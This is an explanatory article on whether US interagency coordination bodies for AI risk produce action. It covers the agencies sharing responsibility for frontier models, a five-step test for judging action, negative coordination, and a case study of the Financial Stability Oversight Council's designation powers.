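# Interagency coordination bodies for AI risk and whether they produce action

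## What is an interagency coordination body, and why is one wanted for AI?

An interagency coordination body is a standing or temporary group through which several government agencies share information, settle disagreements or plan joint work. It may be called a council, committee, board or task force. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, date the practice in the United States to the early years of the republic and mention the federal response to the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794 as an early case. Since the late 2010s governments have also set up such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI).

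One reason to want a coordination body for AI is that a single model can concern several agencies at once. In the spring of 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software. The Treasury secretary called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. Such a model also concerns other agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has to defend civilian government networks against anyone who uses it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has some of the government's best cyber specialists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department,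 tests what models can do.

None of these agencies can deal with the model alone. CISA can order a federal agency to fix its software but cannot make an AI developer hand over a model. CAISI can test the model if the developer agrees. A bank examiner can press a bank to fix a vulnerability in its systems but has little authority over the firm that wrote the faulty code.

Overlap of this sort is normal in American law. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites a count in which the average statute delegates tasks to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi call this "shared regulatory space" rather than "redundancy" because the agencies seldom do literally the same thing. More often, each is responsible for part of the problem. They open with President Obama's joke about salmon, which the Interior Department handles in fresh water and the Commerce Department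 handles in salt water.

### The main kinds

*Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (Kaiser 2011), a Congressional Research Service study, reports a search that found 21 uses of "interagency collaboration" in federal statutes but no definition of it. The study's most important distinction in practice is between bodies whose members are equals and take part as much as they choose, and those in which a lead agency, the one responsible for a shared task, can instruct the others.

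Arrangements among equal agencies can fail. Kaiser describes a three-agency committee that oversaw a US environmental satellite program. In 2009, Congress's auditors found that one member was skipping meetings and sometimes contradicting the committee's decisions. By the following year, the joint program had broken up and two of the agencies were buying satellites separately. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency chaired the committee that President Obama created in 2009 to restore the Chesapeake Bay, and it could approve or reject the plans of the six other federal members.

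A council of regulators brings together the heads of agencies that each supervise part of an industry. The standard American example is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its duties include giving financial regulators a forum for disputes over jurisdiction.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is an independent board that investigates accidents, publishes their causes and sends recommendations to regulators and companies. It cannot write rules or impose fines. It is a coordination body only in a loose sense, since no agency has a seat on it, but its reports give several regulators and an industry a single account of what went wrong.

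White House committees have more direct access to the president. The National Security Council (NSC), created in 1947, has several levels of committees, from working-level officials up to the president. If officials at one level cannot agree, they send the dispute to the next level up, which is called escalation.

Congress or the president sometimes prefers a single coordinating office, led by one official with a staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), created by law in 2021, had a large mandate and, according to Horizon, a few dozen people in mid-2026. The director of national intelligence is among the most powerful of these coordinators, with some influence over the budgets and personnel of the intelligence agencies. Kaiser thought those powers "arguably unrivaled" among interagency arrangements. But Freeman and Rossi point out that the director still had to coordinate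 with the Defense Department's own intelligence units.

A temporary task force is meant to dissolve after a deadline. The current American example for AI is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names the director of national intelligence as its head, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to do its work (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). At the launch, Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

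### Where such a body gets its power

That omission matters because a coordination body has no powers of its own by default. A US agency has the powers that statutes give it, and meeting with other agencies does not add to them. If Congress wants a council to be able to demand documents or issue orders, it has to write that into law. The president can set up a body without Congress, within the funding Congress provides, and can lend it his authority over officials he can dismiss. Where Congress gave a decision to an agency rather than to him, the law may limit how far he can force the agency to coordinate, though Freeman and Rossi add that officials resist a president "at their political peril".

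Executive Order 14409, the administration's main order on AI security, shows the limits of interagency coordination. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by stating that advanced AI requires "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", and it assigns joint tasks with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. It ends by stating that nothing in it impairs the authority that law grants to any department, and that everything depends on available funds. Most executive orders include similar language, but it describes those limits accurately. One of the joint tasks was a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observed that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it in the 2027 budget.

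An agency with a seat on a council (a member agency) also still depends on its own committees in Congress for its budget and mandate. Freeman and Rossi describe how arrangements that divide responsibility between agencies, once in place, win defenders in those committees, in the agencies themselves and among the industries they deal with. A Treasury official who gives way to the NSA in a meeting therefore has to explain the concession to people who did not attend.

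However, White House advisers often have no statutory authority over anyone and still get agencies to act, because people believe they speak for the president. The Regulatory Review's *We Live in an Interagency World* (2013) argues more broadly that coordination can strengthen presidential control, contrary to the usual view. Such control is an advantage for a body that is supposed to produce action, but it is less welcome where an agency's findings ought to be independent. In November 2026, for example, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although their unit belongs to the Commerce Department.

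### Which US agencies hold which part of AI risk

The table shows how the work was divided in the second half of 2026. The executive order calls a model a "covered frontier model" if its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. In general use, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

| Agency | Its part of AI risk | What it can legally do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: CAISI | Measuring dangerous capabilities, including cyber and biological ones | Test models that developers share by agreement; help industry write voluntary standards |
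| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Foreign access to AI chips and, since June 2026, to a frontier model | Enforce export controls, which bind companies |
| NSA (part of Defense) | Foreign hacking; classified networks; classified tests of models | Decide which models count as covered frontier models; the order does not oblige developers to submit them |
| Treasury | Security of the financial system | Convene banks and regulators; run the clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily |
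| CISA (part of Homeland Security) | Civilian federal networks; 16 sectors of critical infrastructure | Issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies; mostly guidance and services for private operators |
| Energy and its laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological expertise; supercomputers; classified test sites | Carry out research and tests, including for other agencies |
| Defense | Military AI, including autonomous weapons | Set rules for its own forces and terms for what it buys |
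| FTC | Harm to consumers | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices; order companies to supply information |

The binding powers in the table cover federal agencies, exports, military purchases and conduct toward consumers. No agency has general power to inspect a frontier model before release, and the executive order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. So a council of these agencies would start with plenty of expertise but very little direct authority over AI developers.

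Agencies' responsibilities also shift. Horizon says the Treasury had very limited involvement in AI policy six months before it became one of the leading players. The division of responsibilities between the NSA and CAISI is the least settled. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's web page under its newer name, lists the unit as the lead for unclassified model evaluations, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, counted more than 40 completed evaluations in 2026. The executive order nonetheless assigned the classified benchmark to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, which were to consult NIST. By August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research,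 according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The case for a council

Supporters of a council can point first to gaps in how responsibilities are now assigned. The current agencies lead because frontier models caused alarm first in cybersecurity. The executive order gives the Energy Department nothing to do, although its weapons laboratories have deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats (a companion memorandum on national security does give it work). If the next alarm comes from biology, different agencies will have to take the lead, and the order assigns nobody to prepare the handover.

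Avoiding duplication is a weaker argument for a coordination body, at least so far. Both the NSA and CAISI assess models' cyber abilities, and a developer might well have to answer the same questions twice. But the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, so the waste may be small.

Conflicting orders are a more serious problem. In June 2026 the White House offered developers a voluntary review of their models, and that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to one of those models. A company deciding whether to volunteer would want to know which policy applied to it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the episode affects companies' compliance. A council with the authority to decide beforehand which policy applied might have given companies one answer.

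A coordination body is also wanted for emergencies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) starts from the premise that no single actor has authority over every domain a serious AI failure would touch. Without a standing venue, officials and companies would first have their most important conversations in the middle of the crisis. Mengesha takes the remedy from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, where institutions decide in advance who must convene and who must escalate. The paper concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because those fields have fairly clear categories of incident and had decades to build trust, and AI has neither.

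The drawback of coordination is that meetings take time, and agreement takes longer. Freeman and Rossi reply that this should be weighed against the inconsistency and confusion that agencies sharing a problem would otherwise face, which seems right but incomplete. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, raises a different worry, that institutions that only coordinate amplify what their members already agree on, and that the best-resourced efforts tend to set the shared position. Stix was writing about international and European bodies, but the point also applies to a US council on AI. It would probably lean toward the NSA, which has a large technical staff, and away from CISA, which had lost about a third of its people in a year.

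### The alternatives

One alternative to a coordination body is a single AI agency. An agency head has far more control over the agency's staff and money than a council's chair has over its other members, so a merger should replace negotiation with instruction. Stix adds that building a new institution can be quicker and cheaper than reforming an old one, but warns that early design choices are hard to undo.

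Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies works. Their main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled after the attacks of September 11, 2001 from parts of the government that had been spread over more than forty agencies. Disputes over drug trafficking and immigration control persisted, and whether the merger improved efficiency remained, in their words, "highly debatable". Congress also rarely agrees to merge agencies outside an emergency. It left the two main regulators of financial markets separate even when it rewrote financial law in 2010. A new AI agency would also be unlikely to take over bank supervision or foreign intelligence, so it would still have to coordinate with the agencies that do that work.

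Designating a lead agency requires less from Congress. The Secret Service leads security at major public events, and at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington it worked with 23 other federal and local bodies. Kaiser notes that the statute only authorizes it "to participate", yet nobody disputes its lead. But securing an event is a job with a set place and date, unlike managing AI risk. Choosing the lead agency for AI would also be contentious. The NSA has the skills but works in secret, while CAISI is a civilian body with no power to compel anyone. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

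The last option is to create no new body. An existing one can take on new work, as the Committee on National Security Systems did under the 2026 order. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes it as an interagency body set up in 1990 for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Agencies can also coordinate without being told to, and according to *When we walk in the White House*, most interagency policymaking is voluntary. Freeman and Rossi mention a group of career officials from across the government who had met over lunch for 25 years to exchange information. They also describe how the environmental and road safety regulators, whose staff often met daily, wrote a joint rule on car emissions and fuel economy.

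Voluntary work of this kind depends on the agencies seeing a shared benefit. Freeman and Rossi conclude that when conflict is high, joint policymaking needs a process for resolving disputes and someone who can make the final decision. The contest between the NSA and CAISI over who tests frontier models already seems to need an arbiter.

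## How can one tell whether such a body produces action?

The NSA and CAISI may need an arbiter, but appointing one would settle nothing unless the agencies then behaved differently. A test for action therefore has to follow a coordination body's work out of the meeting room, to the agencies that hold legal powers and from there to companies. It has five steps:

1. The body meets.
2. It publishes something, such as a strategy, a report or a list of recommendations.
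3. It makes a decision that some member opposed or would not have made alone.
4. A member agency uses its powers accordingly, for example by issuing a rule or refusing an export license.
5. Companies behave differently, or the level of risk changes.

Meetings and publications are the easiest to count, because the body controls both, but they are the weakest evidence of action. An official can attend a meeting without giving anything up, and staff can write a report around almost any disagreement. FSOC's annual reports, for example, show that the council meets and writes, but not that it uses its powers. Meeting a presidential deadline can also be weak evidence, because presidents sometimes order only a document. Freeman and Rossi cite three examples of agencies that met presidential directives, but only the joint rule on cars was binding on an industry. The other two were task force reports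 on carbon capture and ocean policy.

A contested decision is better evidence that the body produces action than an uncontested one. If every member would have done the same thing alone, the body has added little except perhaps speed. Signs that a decision was contested include a dissenting vote, a draft that changed between meetings, or an agency dropping a position it had announced.

Counting meetings and signed agreements can make a coordination body look successful when it has changed little, as happened with permits for power lines. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays in approving large lines across federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the agencies involved. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, with the department in the lead, but Freeman and Rossi found that it had little effect. Developers still went from one agency to the next, and the delays continued.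 In 2009, after months of negotiation, the agencies signed a new agreement that moved the lead to other agencies (for federal land, the departments that manage it), set timelines and required a single record for each project.

The car rule got much further. The industry faced three sets of standards, two federal and one from California. While writing the joint rule, the road safety regulator revised its economic model using research from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the EPA accepted the regulator's time limits on banking credits. Each agency probably made concessions it would not have made alone. Both then used their legal powers, and the major carmakers promised in writing not to sue. The rule projected an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. Freeman and Rossi published in 2012, so they could report the projection but not the result. Freeman had also worked in the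 White House on several of the policies they describe, so she had inside knowledge of them but may have judged them more favorably.

Joint rules are at least easy to count. They made up 139 of 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or 3.9%. That figure understates coordination, since agencies can also align rules they issue separately.

### A worked example: 40 recommendations

Suppose a council issues 40 recommendations on AI security, agencies adopt 30 of them within two years, and the council announces a success rate of 75%.

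Of the 40 recommendations, 24 repeated something an agency had already said it would do, and agencies adopted 22 of those. The other 16 were new, and agencies adopted 8 of them.

Agencies might have adopted some of those 8 anyway, because they also get ideas from Congress, auditors, companies and their own staff. To estimate how many, an evaluator could check how often the same agencies adopted similar proposals from other sources. If they adopted a quarter of these within two years, one would expect them to have adopted 4 of the 16 new recommendations without the council. The council's contribution is then 8 − 4 = 4 recommendations, or 10% of the original 40.

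Nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the body, and the answer depends heavily on how one estimates it. If agencies would have adopted half of the new recommendations unprompted, the council contributed nothing, but if they would have adopted none, it contributed 8. The calculation also gives the council no credit for the 24 old plans, which is a little harsh because a council may stop an agency from quietly dropping a plan. It also doesn't weight recommendations by importance, and one that leads to a binding order on AI developers could matter more than the other 39 together.

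In real records, it is also hard to decide what counts as "adopted." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tracks what happens to its recommendations, and its *Government Performance Management* (2023) includes two relevant cases. In January 2021, GAO repeated its advice that the health department set a time frame for a national plan to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. It closed the recommendation in April 2022 because vaccines were by then widely available. In the other case, GAO told the State Department to involve other agencies in planning a new cyber bureau, and counted the advice as implemented once the department had consulted their senior officials. This was fair because GAO had asked for consultation, but it doesn't show whether the consultation changed the department's plan.

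### Negative coordination

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf has a good explanation for why coordination bodies often produce agreeable documents and few hard decisions. In "negative coordination", an agency checks only whether its proposal would hurt the other agencies. Any of them can veto it, so the proposals that survive are those that hurt none of them. Scharpf and Renate Mayntz found this pattern in the German federal ministries in the 1970s (Scharpf and Mohr 1994, *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*). Ministries designed their proposals to avoid each other's objections because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while a dispute remained open. In "positive coordination", members pool what each of them can do, search for the best joint solution and agree on how to share the burdens.

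Giving several members a veto can make agreement unlikely. Suppose that members' interests are unrelated and that any proposal is as likely to suit a member as not. If a proposal suits one of *n* members, the chance that none of the others objects is 1/2^(*n*−1). That is 1 in 4 for three members and 1 in 128 for eight, the number of agencies and units listed earlier as holding part of AI risk. Real agencies have many interests in common, so their odds are better than this, but each added veto still lowers them.

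Scharpf and Mohr also ran computer simulations in which every player's choice affected everyone else. In one example with four players, a change would gain the first player 77 points and the third player 6, but the second player would lose 40 and the fourth 18. The group would gain a net 25 points. Under negative coordination, the two losers block the change. If the first player can compensate them, it gives them 58 points, keeps 19, and the change goes ahead.

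The table gives the average gains when each player had two options, on a scale where the difference between the group's worst and best possible outcomes is 1.

| Players | Vetoes only, starting from the worst outcome | Vetoes only, random start | With compensation, starting from the worst outcome | With compensation, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
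| 12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With twelve players, almost no proposals pass, even from the worst starting point. In smaller groups, a bad starting point helps proposals pass a great deal, and Scharpf and Mohr suggest that vetoes constrain least when the situation is "really bad for everybody". That may be part of why governments coordinate better after a disaster than before one. Compensation also helps, though agencies cannot always pay each other. GAO advises collaborating agencies to check whether they are permitted to fund one another.

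Scharpf and Mohr call their model deliberately unrealistic, and its random payoffs cannot predict how often a real council will deadlock. The mechanism it isolates is still worrying for AI, because under pure negative coordination one member that prefers the status quo can block any adjustment, even when outside conditions get worse. An agency that benefits from the current division of work could delay a change for a long time while AI models improve.

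Coordination bodies can avoid deadlock. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, argued that negotiators make more progress when they work inside a hierarchy or an established network of cooperation. Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, in *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*, compared three working groups in the German federal government and concluded that such groups are not a general solution to coordination problems. The groups' capacity for positive coordination varied with how each was organized and how its members settled conflicts.

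A unanimous report is therefore hard to interpret. The members may have persuaded each other, or they may have taken out everything that anyone disliked. A recommendation that US agencies "share information" about frontier models would hurt almost nobody, while one that gave all the testing to either CAISI or the NSA would hurt the other. If a council on AI produced only the first kind of recommendation, negative coordination would be the likely reason.

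### What the research on good practice can support

GAO has probably done more than anyone to study how US agencies work together. It recommends eight practices: defining common outcomes, ensuring accountability, bridging organizational cultures, sustaining leadership, clarifying roles, including the relevant participants, pooling resources and information, and keeping written agreements up to date.

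For the 2023 version, GAO's staff reviewed academic literature from 2017 to 2022 and interviewed nine specialists. They also interviewed six senior officials who had won a presidential award and had experience leading interagency work. To find examples, they analyzed 58 past GAO reports from a pool of 224.

This is a sensible way to collect experience, but it cannot show how much difference the practices make, because GAO did not compare groups that followed them with similar groups that did not. GAO asked the interviewees to validate a list it had published in 2012, and it selected past reports partly because they had applied that list. A practice could therefore stay on the list because it works, or because capable officials and auditors all believe it works.

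Most of the eight practices also concern how a group operates. A council could have clear roles, shared definitions and an up-to-date agreement, and still never make a decision that one of its members disliked. The practices on outcomes and accountability are more useful for judging action, because they call for a group to state in advance what should change and how it will track progress. GAO adds that a group may need to stop operating if it cannot agree on an outcome, a tougher standard than most councils face.

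### Why the evidence is often missing

Prevented harms can't be observed directly. If a council persuades a developer to fix a dangerous weakness in a model and no attack follows, the public sees the same thing it would have seen if the council had done nothing and no attacker had tried. GAO faced a similar problem when it examined federal efforts to replace radioactive materials in medicine and industry. It found no common goals or measures of progress, and warned about the cost of a dirty bomb. Auditors could establish that the goals were missing, but not how much a better strategy would have lowered the chance of a bomb. An evaluator of an AI council would likewise have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether and how quickly developers fixed the flaws that agencies had reported to them.

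Secrecy hides even those signs. Freeman and Rossi note that agencies leave many of their agreements unpublished, that no central database of them exists, and that courts can rarely enforce them. Classified work is even harder to follow. Because the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applied it differently after hearing from CAISI. If a secret body shows no public sign of action, that should therefore not count for or against it.

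The law can require a public record where secrecy is unnecessary. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, an interagency committee recommends chemicals for the EPA to target, and the EPA must either act or publish its reasons for not acting. This kind of rule, which lawyers call "comply or explain", is mainly meant to put pressure on the agency, but it also lets anyone see which recommendations the agency refused. Researchers can check the response to each recommendation, much as they have with presidential orders on AI.

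Councils are also hard to judge because they often inherit disputes that nobody else could settle. Agencies that already agree may never need a formal body. Congress stepped in on power lines only after years of delay. A council that settles one in five of such disputes may be doing well. It is fairer to compare its results with the state of the same dispute before the council took it up, or with a similar dispute that no council handled, than with the record of an informal group of officials who get along.

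### Does talk have value of its own?

Defenders of councils that decide little often reply that the meetings themselves are useful because officials get to know each other, learn what other agencies can do, and find it easier to call each other in a crisis. If they are right, judging a council by its decisions will undervalue it until a crisis occurs.

There is some evidence for this. Government Executive (2014) describes a GAO study of four interagency bodies, based on interviews with participants from nine agencies. Officials said that "early wins" had let them build on their working relationships and the team structures they had set up. However, GAO's *Managing for Results* explains that GAO chose the four because they already met its practices for good collaboration, and the officials were describing their own work. They also credited achieving something together, which is rather different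 from talking. Similarly, two agencies that had kept their distance from each other for decades grew closer while working together to produce the car rule.

Agencies also lose contacts when the people who made them leave, which is a serious problem at one shrinking as fast as CISA. Still, investigators could check the claim that talk helps later. After an AI incident, they could ask which officials called each other first, how long they took to share what they knew, and whether they had met through the council.

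## What has the Financial Stability Oversight Council done with its powers?

FSOC is a good body to try the five-step test on because Congress let its members vote to designate a private company for federal supervision, a power most coordination bodies lack. They designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. All four designations had ended by the end of 2018, and FSOC has not designated a company since.

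### Why Congress created it

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each US financial regulator watched its own part of the industry. Some of the companies whose troubles deepened the crisis weren't banks and didn't face the same safety rules. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers dealt in securities, and American International Group (AIG) sold insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers wanted a new regulator for systemic risk, meaning risk to the financial system as a whole. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress instead put the existing regulators on a council.

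FSOC has ten voting members, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it. Eight others head the Federal Reserve, three other agencies that oversee banks and credit unions, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The president appoints the tenth, an insurance expert. Five nonvoting members come from state regulators and two Treasury offices.

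Some of these agencies are run by a bipartisan commission, but only the chair sits on FSOC, and the chair alone decides how to vote. An SEC chair can therefore support something at FSOC that most SEC commissioners oppose.

The Treasury secretary also sets the agenda in practice, and FSOC's priorities change with the secretary. The council's work on climate risk has stopped and started under the last three secretaries. It had the equivalent of only 36 full-time employees in fiscal 2024, though a separate Treasury unit, the Office of Financial Research, collects data for it. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council approved a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027.

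### What each power requires

| Power | How FSOC uses it | Who must then act | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate a nonbank financial company | Two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary | The company, under Federal Reserve supervision | Four companies, 2013–2014 |
| Designate a payment, clearing or settlement system | Two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary | The system, under the Federal Reserve, SEC or CFTC | Eight systems, all in 2012 |
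| Recommend stricter standards to a regulator (section 120 of the act) | Formal proposal with public comment | The regulator, which must comply or explain | One proposal, in 2012 |
| Recommend an answer to a dispute over jurisdiction | Request from the agencies, then a two-thirds vote | Nobody | Never used |
| Set aside a consumer finance rule | Two-thirds vote | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Never used |
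| Make recommendations in an annual report | Vote on the report | Nobody | Every year since 2011 |

With all ten seats filled, a designation needs seven votes. Four members can block it together, and the Treasury secretary can block it alone.

To designate a company, FSOC must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The act lists ten factors to consider, such as debt, size and links to other large firms, and lets FSOC consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. The company can argue its case at a hearing before the final vote. If it loses, it has 30 days to sue, and the court decides only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for whether an agency's decision was unreasoned. FSOC must also review each designation every year.

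The Federal Reserve, not FSOC, supervises the company and writes the stricter standards. These can cover capital, cash reserves, risk management and a plan for an orderly bankruptcy.

No agency has ever asked FSOC to use its power over jurisdictional disputes, though that seems the obvious power for a coordination body to use. The Congressional Research Service adds that members have never publicly shown signs of disagreeing about jurisdiction. It's hard to believe that ten regulators with overlapping duties had no such disagreements in 15 years. More likely, they chose to settle them privately or leave them unsettled rather than let their peers vote on them.

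### Four companies in, four companies out

| Company | Main business | Designated | Released | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal court |

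Some of the votes to designate companies were split, as were some of the votes to release them, so the council made decisions that not all of its members would have made alone.

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation changed a company's behavior. Before FSOC released it, the company sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganized. GE may have had other reasons to shrink its lending arm, but designation gave it a strong incentive, since FSOC can release a company that no longer threatens financial stability. Steven Mnuchin, who was Treasury secretary when FSOC released AIG and Prudential, said in 2019 that designation had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk".

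The evidence is much weaker for AIG and Prudential. FSOC published its reasons for releasing them but redacted so much that outsiders can't easily judge the decisions. Prudential's total assets grew while it was designated. Both releases came after the change of administration in 2017, which probably explains them better than anything the companies did.

The designations also never took full effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve proposed stricter standards for designated nonbanks but never finished them, partly because it struggled to adapt bank rules to other kinds of companies. The Federal Reserve supervised the four companies, but they never had to meet the stricter standards, which were the main purpose of designation.

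The same study gives several reasons why the power became politically untenable. The four designated companies were few enough to complain that FSOC had singled them out. Three of them were insurers, which let the insurance industry argue that Washington was taking over a job Congress had left to the states. FSOC never designated a securities firm, although securities firms had been central to the crisis. It did consider asset managers, but their industry and the SEC reportedly stopped the idea early. If so, a member agency helped keep the council out of that agency's territory, as Scharpf's account of negative coordination would predict.

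The designations of payment and clearing systems have been much less contentious. In July 2012 FSOC voted unanimously to designate eight of them, including the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Options Clearing Corporation, and all eight remain designated. They kept their existing regulators, and the new standards resembled the old ones. They also gained benefits, including access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, whereas designated insurers got a new regulator and no comparable benefit.

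### The MetLife ruling

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court in Washington threw out its designation. *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) summarizes the court's three objections: FSOC had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble, had not adequately specified and quantified how that trouble would spread to the financial system, and had not considered what designation would cost MetLife.

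The objections on likelihood and cost matter most, because the act mentions neither by name. It can be read as requiring FSOC to determine only whether the company's distress, if it occurred, could threaten the financial system. FSOC had done this. But the court held that the act also required FSOC to weigh the cost to the company, and found it arbitrary to count the benefits of designation but not the costs. The court also found that FSOC had not properly followed its own designation process, as GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) explains.

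A hypothetical example shows how much difference the two requirements make. Suppose an insurer's collapse would cost the economy $200 billion, and the chance of a collapse in any year is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $200 million a year. Supervision that halves the chance is worth $100 million a year. If it costs the company $150 million a year, designation fails the test, even though a collapse would be a disaster.

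If the chance is really 1 in 500, the benefit doubles to $200 million a year and designation passes. Nobody can reliably tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000 for a large company that has never collapsed, so the decision depends on a number that the company's lawyers can always dispute. But a regulator that ignores likelihood and cost could justify supervising almost any large company, so it isn't unreasonable for a court to want some limit.

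FSOC appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, under the new administration. As a result, no higher court has decided whether the judge read the act correctly. The ruling still puts any future designation at risk, because the next company to face one would probably make the same arguments.

### How the bar moved

The act gives FSOC little direction on how to choose companies, so FSOC publishes its own guidance, which a later council can replace. FSOC has replaced the guidance twice, and in March 2026 it proposed replacing it again.

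| Guidance | Regulate activities before companies? | Cost-benefit analysis? | Assess likelihood of distress? | What counts as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No such priority | No | Not done for MetLife | "Significant" damage to the wider economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe" damage |
| 2023 | No such priority | No | No | A lower threshold than in 2019 |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Back to the 2019 threshold |

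An "activities-based approach" means dealing with a risky practice wherever it occurs, instead of singling out the firms most exposed to it. Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would designate a company only if that approach could not adequately address the risk. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance removed this condition and the cost-benefit and likelihood tests, describing them as "unwarranted hurdles".

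The 2026 proposal largely restores the 2019 version. FSOC's members voted for the proposal unanimously, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. It also adds an "off-ramp" before designation, in which FSOC would tell a company or its regulators what would remove the threat and allow time to do it. FSOC could vote to send agencies written requests to address a risk, which are less formal than section 120 recommendations. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), FSOC would also, for the first time, count "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when it looks for risks to stability, so a regulation could itself be listed as a risk.

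Debevoise, another law firm, expects in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal will lengthen and narrow the path to designation. At its July 2026 meeting, FSOC discussed the public comments and was still working toward a final version. The only votes reported from its September meeting were on its budget and minutes.

These revisions have had little visible effect on companies. FSOC designated no companies under the strict 2019 guidance, and there is no public record that it began to consider any under the looser 2023 guidance. Whether the members, above all the Treasury secretary, are willing to designate companies seems to matter more than the written test. A strict test may still constrain a future council that wants to designate a company, because it would first have to spend months rewriting the guidance or risk losing in court for ignoring it.

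### The one time it moved a regulator

FSOC's clearest success in pressuring an agency came in 2012, over money market funds. These funds buy short-term debt, and investors treat them much like bank accounts. If investors fear losses, they may all withdraw at once, which forces the funds to sell quickly and can cut off borrowers who depend on them.

The SEC regulates money market funds. Its chair wanted reforms, but a majority of the commissioners would not vote for them, and she reportedly asked FSOC to step in. In November 2012 FSOC used section 120 to publish proposed recommendations to the SEC and invited public comment. If FSOC had made them final, the SEC would have had to adopt them or explain why it had not. In 2014 the SEC issued its own reforms and wrote that it had considered FSOC's proposal among other options.

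FSOC never made the recommendations final, so the proposal alone may have been enough to get the SEC to act. It helped that the proposal set out specific changes and named a single regulator, that the SEC already had the legal power to act, and that its head supported FSOC. But the SEC had a new chair by 2014 and might have acted anyway, so the case suggests that FSOC's pressure worked but doesn't prove it.

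GAO found that the SEC's reforms did not prevent runs when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the assets of institutional prime funds, which lend to companies as well as to the government. FSOC had helped get a reluctant SEC to issue a binding rule, which met the fourth step of the test, but the rule did not meet the fifth.

### Advice to nobody in particular

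In 2023 GAO reported that FSOC had in recent years used only its nonbinding recommendations. GAO's auditors sent questionnaires to 14 of the 15 member agencies and interviewed staff and four outside experts. They also read every recommendation in the annual reports from 2015 to 2022 on six kinds of risk, including climate risk, real estate and financial innovation.

Of 164 recommendations, 90 did not name anyone to carry them out, and only 22 named a particular organization. Twelve gave a date or timeline. Some recommendations contained several actions, and nearly half of the actions were to assess, monitor, coordinate, consider or do something similar.

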